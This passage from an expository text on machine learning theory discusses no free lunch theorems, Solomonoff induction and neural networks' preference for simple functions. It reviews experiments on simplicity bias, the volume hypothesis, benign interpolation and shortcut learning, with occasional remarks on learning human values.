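Even if simple targets are common, one could ask why a learner should expect the next one to be simple. Appealing to past success is circular, as Hume objected, because it relies on the same kind of inference that needs justifying. Rathmanner and Hutter believe that Solomonoff's work offers a way around this objection, and that it arguably solves the problem of formalizing the best possible inductive inference.

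Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one symbol at a time by combining the predictions of all computable hypotheses. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The same method can handle classification by treating the examples as one sequence of inputs and labels and predicting the next label.

The method limits how much worse the combination can predict than any one of its hypotheses. Suppose loss is measured in bits, so that giving the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of loss and giving it 1/4 adds two. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the combination's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than 10 bits, on any sequence of any length. This is because the probability that the combination gives to a sequence is a weighted sum, and one term in the sum is 1/1,024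 times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. So if any computable hypothesis predicts well, the combination eventually does too, even if nobody knows in advance which hypothesis that will be.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the no free lunch theorems, which weight all sequences equally. Under that weighting, nearly every sequence is incomputable, and all the hypotheses may do badly on such a sequence.

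Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the method still isn't a universal answer. His main objection builds on Putnam's proof that every prediction algorithm fails on some computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never gives the actual next symbol more than an even chance. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence therefore can't be computable. Later versions of Solomonoff's method loosen the definition of a hypothesis, but their predictions remain incomputable. A program can produce estimates that approach each prediction, but it can't determine how close they are.

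Defenders reply that the method is an ideal for practical learners to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter write that arguably any useful computable approach does approximate it in some way. Sterkenburg argues that this makes the idea empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time. Every approximation also loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

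The choice of language also matters for the ideal itself. Two versions of the Solomonoff prior, based on different languages, can assign a given sequence probabilities that differ by any factor. The guarantee also does not depend on simplicity, since the 10-bit limit holds for any hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1/1,024, however complicated it is. The proof requires only that every computable hypothesis have some positive weight, so the advice that follows from it is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg questions whether so much mathematics was needed to reach that advice.

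He seems to be right about the guarantee. Simplicity does matter in Lattimore and Hutter's limit on errors, but only for targets that are simple in the chosen language, so that result is conditional too. Sterkenburg draws the same lesson for neural networks, arguing that researchers who find a bias toward simple functions still have to ask which data that bias suits.

### Justification relative to a model

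Sterkenburg and Grünwald look for a more modest justification. They argue that Hume's argument and much of the debate about the theorems share a questionable premise, that successful learning must rest on one general assumption about the regularity of the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a logical error in the reasoning behind this premise. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one.

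The user of a standard method can supply such a local assumption as a model, a family of candidate rules. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, and supplies rules based on income and debt. From its lending experience, it has reason to think that some rule in the family predicts well. Learning theory then gives it reason to trust a method that comes close to the best rule in the family. If the rules were based on borrowers' birthdays instead, the same method would come just as close to the best one, but the result would be useless because no rule in that family predicts well.

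The bank's inferences from its lending experience also need assumptions, and those assumptions need justification in turn. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than a single enormous assumption about nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, and they accept that the regress soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's original problem.

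The account fits neural networks less well than it fits the bank. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that in deep learning the boundary between method and model is contentious. The family of functions that a large network can express is so broad that choosing it rules out very little, and nobody writes down the rest of the network's bias in a form that a user could compare with the problem. So, unlike the bank, a developer who trains a network on examples of good conduct can't justify the result by pointing to a stated assumption.

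### Choosing methods by their past success

Schurz tries to justify combining forecasts, a method he calls meta-induction, without making any assumptions about the world. The method combines forecasters much as Solomonoff's combines hypotheses, but it draws on a finite pool of methods that people actually have.

Wolpert denies that this solves Hume's problem and doubts that it describes science. Scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, whereas the guarantees apply to a forecaster who reconsiders after every observation. He also rejects the claim that such a method will be successful "no matter the course of nature, if any method is". In his example, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation always make opposite predictions, so their error rates add up to 1. Cross-validation therefore does worse than a coin toss under any prior that lets anti-cross-validation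 do better than one.

Schurz also argues that a fair prior would give equal weight to each possible frequency of 1s instead of each possible sequence. For three symbols, the number of 1s can be zero, one, two or three, and each possibility gets a weight of 1/4. The sequence 0, 0, 0 is the only one without a 1, so it has the full 1/4. Three sequences contain a single 1, including 0, 0, 1, so each has 1/12. After two zeros, the chance of a third is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/4 + 1/12, which is 3/4. This prior permits learning from experience, whereas equal weights on sequences would leave the chance at 1/2 whatever the first two symbols were.

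Wolpert replies that physics supports equal weights on sequences. Statistical physicists treat every detailed arrangement of the tiny magnets in a piece of iron, for example, as equally probable, and thousands of experiments support the resulting predictions. Giving equal weight to each value of the average magnetization would contradict those results. This is a good reason not to treat Schurz's prior as correct everywhere. It's less clear that this counts against using his prior for the problems people give to learners, since most of those involve much more order than the microscopic state of a metal. There are no good grounds for treating either prior as the neutral one.

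### A test for explanations of learning

The theorems also rule out any explanation of why learning succeeds that leaves out the match between the learner's bias and the problem. If a property unrelated to the problem were enough to explain a learner's success, the learner would succeed on every target, which no learner does, because it has that property whatever the target is.

This test rules out a popular explanation of deep learning, that neural networks work because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. A network that can represent the copying rule from the number puzzle can also represent the cubic rule, so this ability can't explain why training would find one and not the other. Several older methods can also approximate any continuous function, but they do much worse on many of the tasks at which networks excel. A perfect fit to a million examples can't explain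 why training would find one rule either, because both rules fit the examples.

A learner's preference for simplicity explains its success only if the problems it faces are simple by the same measure. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that learners have this preference and that the problems are simple in this way. Their explanation therefore has the form that the theorems require, although they want to keep the theorems out of such discussions. They are right that the theorems don't show which bias to choose.

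The test also applies to claims about human values. A developer might expect a system to extend people's values correctly because it is very capable, or because its training included millions of examples of good conduct. Neither reason shows which functions the system's bias favors or why the intended values would be among them, and a proxy could fit the same examples. The test doesn't show that learning human values is impossible. Neural networks recognize objects in photographs well, even though that task is also impossible without assumptions about the target.

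## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and why?

Designers don't specify which functions a neural network favors, so researchers have to find out by experiment. A network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, and the multipliers, called weights, determine which function it computes. The weights start at random values. Training then adjusts them, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. In the most common version, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small batch of examples. A preference for simple functions could come from the architecture, which fixes how the network combines its weights, from gradient descent, or from both.

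### Networks with random weights

An untrained network shows what the architecture contributes. The prior over functions gives each function the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it.

A tiny network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by its own weight, adds a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the third number are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, there are eight equally likely settings. Three of them give a network that outputs 0 for every input, so that function has a prior probability of 3/8. The other five settings each give a different function. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four possible pairs of inputs, so ten functions never occur. A large enough network can compute every function of its inputs, but its settings are also spread very unevenly among those functions.

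In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that this unevenness favors simple functions and helps to explain why networks generalize. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the prior in their experiments approximately obeyed the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the prior probability of the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, the limit on P(f) halves with every extra bit of complexity, much like the weights in the Solomonoff prior. The estimate came from Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files, which shortens a list of outputs by finding repeated patterns.

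A general argument explains why such a bound should hold. Suppose f has a probability of 1/1,024. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,024 functions can be at least that probable. If we rank functions from most to least probable, f is therefore among the first 1,024, and ten bits are enough to give its position. A program that produces the ranking, together with those ten bits, describes f. So if the program is short, functions that come up often must have short descriptions. The same argument applies to many other processes that turn random inputs into outputs.

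However, the bound is only an upper limit. The equal weights of the no free lunch theorems also satisfy it, because they make every function extremely rare, including the simple ones. The bound therefore doesn't show how strongly a network prefers simple functions, and the strength of that preference makes a large difference to how well the network learns.

### How strong must the preference be?

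Earlier studies had found that neural networks favor simple functions and generalize well, but researchers couldn't easily change the preference, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for the good results. Mingard and colleagues found that they could adjust the preference by changing the spread of the random initial weights, called the weight scale here. Each unit in their networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed curve called an activation function, in this case tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Small weights keep the units on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Large weights make the units act more like switches, and many layers of switches produce functions whose output jumps around as the input changes. Increasing the weight scale therefore weakens the network's preference for simple functions.

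Their main experiment used seven-bit inputs. There are 128 such inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways to label them with 0 or 1, each of which is a different function. They trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the inputs until the networks labeled all 64 correctly, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

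When the target was simple, networks with a weight scale of 1 made significantly fewer errors than networks with a weight scale of 8. The advantage shrank as targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. At scale 1, training most often found a function simpler than the target, while at scale 8 it typically found a more complex one. Averaged over all 2^128 targets, these learners would still have the same error rate.

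The networks at scale 8 did prefer simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were each about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this preference was too weak to outweigh the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The table compares two invented priors, one that halves a function's weight for every extra bit and one that halves it for every two extra bits.

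| Complexity | Approximate number of functions | Combined weight, halving every bit | Combined weight, halving every two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 | 1 thousand |
| 60 bits | 10^18 | 1 | 1 billion |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 1 | 1 quadrillion |

When a function's weight halves with every added bit of complexity, the decrease exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions, so each level of complexity gets the same total weight. Mingard and colleagues found nearly equal totals at scale 1. When the weight halves only every two bits, a single 20-bit function still outweighs a single 100-bit function by about a trillion to one, but there are so many 100-bit functions that together they get far more weight than all the 20-bit functions.

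Training data don't necessarily make up for this. Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits and the network sees 64 labels. A complex function unrelated to the target matches all 64 with probability 2^−64, so about 2^64 of the roughly 2^128 functions with a complexity of 128 bits fit the data. If the weight halves every two bits, each of these functions has a weight of 2^−64, which gives them a combined weight of 1. The target's weight is 2^−10, about a thousandth of that, so a random draw from the functions that fit will almost always return a wrong one. If the weight halves every bit, the complex functions that fit have a combined weight of 2^−64, while the target has a weight of 2^−20 and outweighs them by about 18 trillion to one.

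In another test, with 100 training examples, the researchers threw away every learned function above a chosen limit on complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that, the random learner's errors grew steadily, but those of the networks at scale 1 hardly changed. The networks' preference for simplicity had the same effect as a limit, but didn't require anyone to know the target's complexity.

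Large initial weights might also have hurt the networks in another way, such as by making them harder to train. To check what the prior alone could explain, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the examples. The results matched the main trends in the trained networks at both scales, which is good evidence that the prior was responsible.

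Experiments on image recognition gave similar results. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks with larger weight scales or more layers made more errors on new images. For MNIST, the researchers also found that untrained networks computed more complex functions when the weight scale was larger. When they made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, the strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. These networks were too large for the researchers to make the full prediction, so the evidence that the same explanation applies is the similarity of the results. The researchers also say that they have explained only why large networks generalize at all. Gradient descent may partly explain why some generalize better than others.

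### Early tests on language models

Goldblum and colleagues, who had shown that the labels in many real datasets can be compressed, tested whether language models prefer simple sequences in experiments first published in 2023. They generated number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from 0. They then measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

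GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested an older model, GPT-2, with random weights instead of trained ones. It generated sequences of ten symbols, each 0 or 1. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Coin tosses would produce all 1,024 sequences equally often, but the untrained model produced the simple ones exponentially more often. The trained GPT-2 had an even stronger preference. This shows that part of the preference exists before training, although repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity.

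They also trained small convolutional networks, which are designed to detect patterns among neighboring pixels in images, on tables of data such as airline delays. Each column of a table became one pixel, so neighboring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers calculated a guaranteed upper limit on each network's error, based on how far the trained network could be compressed. For example, if a network can be compressed to 1,000 bits and was trained on 100,000 examples, then with 99 percent confidence its error on new examples from the same source is at most about 6 percentage points higher than its training error. The limits were close to the networks' actual errors, so simplicity could account for nearly all of their success on the tables.

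The simplicity that networks favor differs somewhat from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalize well.

### Which parts of a network favor simplicity?

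Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that a neural network's preference for simple functions depends on components its designers choose, and that neural networks in general have no such preference. They drew random weights for many architectures and computed each network's output over a grid of inputs. They measured complexity by how rapidly the output varied across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

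Networks with ReLUs almost always computed simple functions. A ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without making it more complex. The networks still tended to compute simple functions when the researchers added more layers. With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, larger weights and extra layers made the functions much more complex, which fits what Mingard and colleagues found for tanh.

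Two other common components favored simplicity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the activation functions. They kept complexity low regardless of the number of layers. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, which removed the effect of large weights. Networks became more complex when their internal signals multiplied one another, as they do in the attention layers of transformers. The number of units in each layer made no difference to complexity.

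Teney and colleagues then built a network with no preference between smooth and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the result was practically useless. So any preference gradient descent itself has wasn't enough to make this network useful.

They also tested tasks on which a preference for simplicity is a handicap. The networks had to add several whole numbers and judge the remainder after dividing the total by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the correct label changes as the total goes up. ReLU networks learned the version with 10. On the other two, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers scaled up the signals going into those functions, and the best setting was higher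 for the more complex tasks. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity helps but doesn't guarantee success. (A simple rule can also fit the training data and be the wrong one, which is a different problem.)

Transformers responded similarly. An untrained GPT-2 generated simpler sequences when the researchers replaced its usual activation function with ReLUs, and more complex ones when they used tanh or sine functions.

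Teney and colleagues suggest that components like ReLUs became popular because researchers kept whatever worked on real data. If so, much of the match between neural networks' bias and real problems came from trial and error. Researchers selected architectures mainly for accuracy on tasks such as recognizing images and predicting text, so the match may not extend to other kinds of problems.

### Can random guessing replace gradient descent?

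Guess and check draws random network weights until a draw fits the training data. It is far too slow to be useful, but it doesn't use gradient descent, so if the networks it finds generalize well, the architecture must be responsible. This would support the volume hypothesis, which holds that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well. On this view, gradient descent finds functions that generalize mainly because they take up so much of weight space.

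In theory, guess and check can learn simple targets. Suppose one random draw in a million computes the target function. The method then needs at most a million draws on average, so in effect it picks from a list of about a million functions. A standard guarantee for a list that long limits the error to roughly ln(1,000,000)/m after m training examples, or 1.4 percent after 1,000. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this reasoning to two papers from 2024. The reasoning works only if random draws produce the target often enough, and they almost never produce a patternless target.

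*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared guess and check with stochastic gradient descent on small training sets. The two methods reached comparable accuracy on new cases, as did other methods that don't use gradients. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the ability to generalize doesn't depend strongly on how a network is trained. Teney and colleagues later found that the result disappears in networks whose architecture has no preference for smooth functions, which supports the view that the architecture matters.

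*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) showed that the comparison had been unfair to gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had started their networks with unusually large weights. In such a network, the measured error is almost zero as soon as all the training labels are right, so gradient descent nearly stops there. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 small image networks, using 16 training images to tell handwritten zeros from sevens. With the large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3 percent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

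They also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the training images perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. This counts against the volume hypothesis, at least for small training sets, because it means the best functions take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks, with more units in each layer, did better after gradient descent but not after guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the training method. With more layers, guess and check always did worse, and gradient descent did worse or stayed the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training data. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, and add that deeper networks can do well when there are more data. Their experiments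 covered only tasks with two labels and at most 32 training images, because the number of tries needed rises so quickly with the number of images. For 32 random labels, blind guessing would take about four billion tries on average.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a standard simplified model in which each layer of the network is a matrix (a grid of numbers) and the network multiplies the layers together. A typical task is to fill in the missing entries of a table. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and describe matrix factorization as the first standard setting where this method is provably inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that guess and check generalizes better as the number of layers grows.

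Depth has opposite effects in the theorem and in Peleg and Hein's experiments, probably because random layers do different things in the two settings. The product of many random matrices tends toward a simple pattern in which every row is nearly a multiple of the same row, and the missing entries often follow that kind of pattern. In an image network, extra layers can instead make the functions more intricate. Neither study supports a general rule about width or depth.

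### What changes with more training data?

Larger training sets might favor the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yang and others that used methods from molecular physics to estimate how common networks are at different test scores. With plenty of training data, the most common networks that fit the data often did as well as carefully trained ones, or better, although in one example this advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

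Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, each set covering ten categories. Direct guessing was infeasible, so they used an algorithm that moves through the possible weight settings and away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already reached often. The strength of the push needed to move it away gives an estimate of how many settings have each combination. To make this feasible, they allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

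The table gives their basic network's accuracy on new MNIST images. "Random" means the most common accuracy among the weight settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent on all images at once | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Random guessing among ten categories would score 10 percent, so the architecture alone scores well above chance. Gradient descent still does better, but its lead shrinks from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, or from 27.4 to 6.7 for the stochastic version. The other networks, and a second dataset of clothing images, gave broadly similar results. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

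The conclusion is weaker if one compares errors instead of accuracies, because differences in accuracy tend to shrink as all the scores approach 100 percent. On MNIST, the random network in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all images at once when there are 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. The ratio also rises for the other two architectures tested on MNIST, though it falls for all three on the clothing images and for the basic network when the comparison is with stochastic gradient descent. Even with 600 images, gradient descent is more accurate in every comparison. These results suggest that the architecture supplies enough of a preference for simplicity to make learning possible and that gradient descent improves on it substantially.

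Pakman and colleagues also criticize the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a function generalizes well depends on the target, so no architecture can give well-generalizing functions a large volume for every target. An architecture can give simple functions a large volume, and these generalize well if the target is simple too.

### Learning simple patterns first

Gradient descent may add to the preference for simplicity through the order in which networks learn. Arpit and others found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize the noise in their data. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, where the order is the number of inputs that have to be considered together. In text, a rule about which word tends to follow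 "thank" is low-order, while one that applies only to a certain combination of five words is high-order. If training proceeds in this order and stops once the network fits its data, it will tend to stop at a fairly simple function.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tracked how complexity grew during training in Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated its local volume, the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region around the model where its behavior stays almost the same. A model with a smaller volume takes more information to specify, so they treat a smaller volume as a sign of greater complexity. The volume fell sharply at the start of training and then declined smoothly. They estimated the finished model's volume at 1 in 10^360,000,000.

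### From small networks to large language models

That estimate shows why nobody can run guess and check on a language model to see what its architecture would do alone. It doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, because it covers only one region. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, each region can be small as long as many separate regions generalize similarly well. The hypothesis depends on their combined size compared with that of the regions that generalize badly, which no one has measured for a language model.

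Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and the other with an added objective of doing badly on a set of images outside the ordinary training data. Both did well on the training images, but the second generalized worse and ended up with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Earlier in training, however, the second version had the larger volume, apparently because the added objective slowed its learning.

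They think the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data, is likely false for real networks. A weaker form, in which this holds only between whole regions of weight settings, seems reasonable to them. They are unsure how accurate their volume estimates are. A simpler version of their method typically gives estimates that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

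Some of the bias in large models may come from training choices that the guess-and-check experiments leave out. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small very strongly favors functions with short programs. By contrast, Scherlis and Belrose suggest that optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. They say this may explain why such optimizers often generalize worse than plain stochastic gradient descent, but they did not test it.

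The question itself is also different for large models. Most of these experiments test which function a small network learns among those that fit the training data perfectly, but a language model never fits its training text perfectly. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the preference for simplicity networks have before training. The tests on GPT-2 and Pythia make it likely that transformers also prefer simple functions, but they don't show whether this preference is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of complex functions.

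The gap is even wider for human values, because developers usually teach a language model how to behave after it has already learned from a vast amount of text. Its weights are far from random by then, and a rule that would take many bits to specify in an untrained network may require only a small change in a model that already represents the relevant concepts. An argument that counts the goals a system might learn would therefore need a prior for the model at that stage, which the experiments on random weights don't provide.

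## Does a simple solution generalize correctly?

A network biased toward simple functions can still learn the wrong one. Many researchers nevertheless treat this bias as a reason to expect good predictions, and call it a form of Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that this reasoning gets its credibility from older theorems about a different kind of simplicity.

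### Simple classes and simple models

The older theorems concern the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. A model here is a single function, such as a network with fixed weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a shopper who uses a mango's color and softness to predict whether it will be good. The shopper plots past mangoes on a chart and looks for a straight line that separates the good ones from the bad. A line can split 1,000 mangoes in at most about a million ways, but there are 2^1,000 (about 10^301) ways to label them good or bad. If the labels had nothing to do with color or softness, almost certainly no line would fit, so a line that does fit probably reflects a real pattern.

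The capacity of a class of models measures how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. A theorem that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 shows that, with enough examples, low capacity makes a large gap between training error and error on new data unlikely, whatever the source of the data. The theorem doesn't assume that straight lines are usually right. If no line separates good mangoes from bad ones well, the shopper will see many errors on the training data and can try another class.

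The models in the class don't have to be simple either. A list of 1,000 intricate rules gets the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 straight lines, because only the size of the list matters. Conversely, the curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, but infinite capacity. Any number of points can be placed so that, however they are labeled, some value of a fits the labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

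In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives the results for a network with about 1.6 million weights, trained on 50,000 images.

| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
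|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images, so it had learned nothing beyond its training set. Memorizing took only a little longer than learning the true labels, and the researchers didn't have to change any settings. A larger network reached 95 percent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

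The experiment showed that gradient descent can reach a very large class of functions. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, and the networks fit whatever random labels the researchers drew, which a small class of functions couldn't do. So we can't apply the shopper's reasoning by supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what a network can express. The usual measures against memorization didn't explain the good results either. With a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped training images, the network in the table scored 89 percent on new images, only about three points more than without these measures.

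Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation. A model interpolates when it fits its training data perfectly, and the interpolation is benign when the model still predicts new cases well. Benign interpolation is especially puzzling when the data are noisy. Suppose 10 percent of the labels in a data source are wrong in an unpredictable way. Every model will then disagree with at least 10 percent of fresh labels, so a model with no training errors will have an error rate at least 10 points higher on new data than on its training data. More data can't shrink this gap below 10 points, so no theorem that guarantees the gap will shrink toward zero can apply to such a model.

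The classical theorems remain true, but they don't explain why these networks succeed. The usual explanation now is that training selects a simple model from the many that fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that "simple" now describes a single model instead of a class, and that they know of no theorem linking a single model's simplicity to generalization the way the classical theorems do for classes. Without such a theorem, the claim that simple models predict well is an assumption about the problem.

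### Simple in which description?

As with the copying and cubic rules in the number puzzle, how simple a single model is depends on how one describes it. Suppose two switches, A and B, control a lamp. The rule "the lamp is on when B is on" looks simpler than "the lamp is on when exactly one switch is on", because it mentions only one switch. But an engineer could record the same information by noting the position of A and whether the two switches differ. The second rule would then need only the entry for whether they differ, while the first would need both entries.

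Capacity doesn't have this problem because it depends on which labelings a class can produce, and these stay the same however we describe the models.

### A theorem about single models

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that benign interpolation does not require a new theory. He shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can behave the same way if a penalty discourages higher powers more than lower powers. The polynomial fits a simple curve to data with a simple pattern, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly.

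Wilson also relies on a long-established theorem that does concern single models, the kind that Goldblum and colleagues used to limit the error of compressed networks. Before seeing any data, choose a code that describes each model as a string of bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

error on fresh draws ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

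Here K(h) is the length of the model's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. The limit is useful for a network that compresses well. But a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits, and the formula allows it a gap of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Description length can therefore distinguish the two networks in the table, which capacity can't do. Researchers have used a theorem of this type to prove, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

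Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such limits are tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is again an assumption about the problem. The proof also works for a code in which the cubic rule from the number puzzle is shorter than the copying rule. It relies only on the scarcity of short descriptions (at most 2^1,000 models can have one of 1,000 bits or fewer), so in that sense it is still a theorem about small classes.

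But Wilson is right that anyone can check the assumption by compressing a trained network, measuring the result and calculating the guarantee. This doesn't explain why the networks that fit real data so often compress well.

### Do real data suit simple models?

The best answer is that real data happen to have patterns that are simple by the networks' own measure. Goldblum and colleagues support this by showing that the labels in many real datasets can be compressed. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't rule this answer out, but they ask what could justify it, and they find the general claim that the world is simple hard to believe. If the success of machine learning is the evidence for that claim, the claim can't also explain that success.

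They consider two more modest versions. The first is that people may put simple patterns into data by how they sort, measure and collect it, though this explains little about internet text, which nobody arranged for the purpose. The second is that networks may suit particular fields. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks exploit well.

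Experiments suggest that how much a bias toward simple functions helps depends on the field. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the activation function that worked best on each dataset. For image classification, a search that began from ReLUs ended close to a smooth variant already in common use, and accuracy barely improved. On 16 tables of real-world data, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that sorts cases by a series of questions. The new activation functions closed that gap, on many of the tables by making the learned functions more complex. On 22 arithmetic tasks, such as addition with numbers that wrap around, a single activation function learned from all of them averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, against 19.9 percent for ReLUs.

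Too strong a preference for simplicity can be a handicap because it makes complex functions hard to find, as Mingard and colleagues warn. The preference seems to match real image data, but someone has to check whether it matches the data in a new field.

### Shortcuts

Data can also contain a simple pattern that isn't the intended one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on new samples from the training distribution but fails after a distribution shift, and says it should also be easy to learn. A rule based on a shortcut is a proxy for the intended rule.

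Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave an early demonstration that a network can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore others. They joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so that a network could use either half to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles among the images had no effect on their predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had no digits to rely on.

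Networks used only the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In an artificial dataset, the simple feature could predict 95 percent of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained on this dataset were wrong on about 5 percent of new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no errors.

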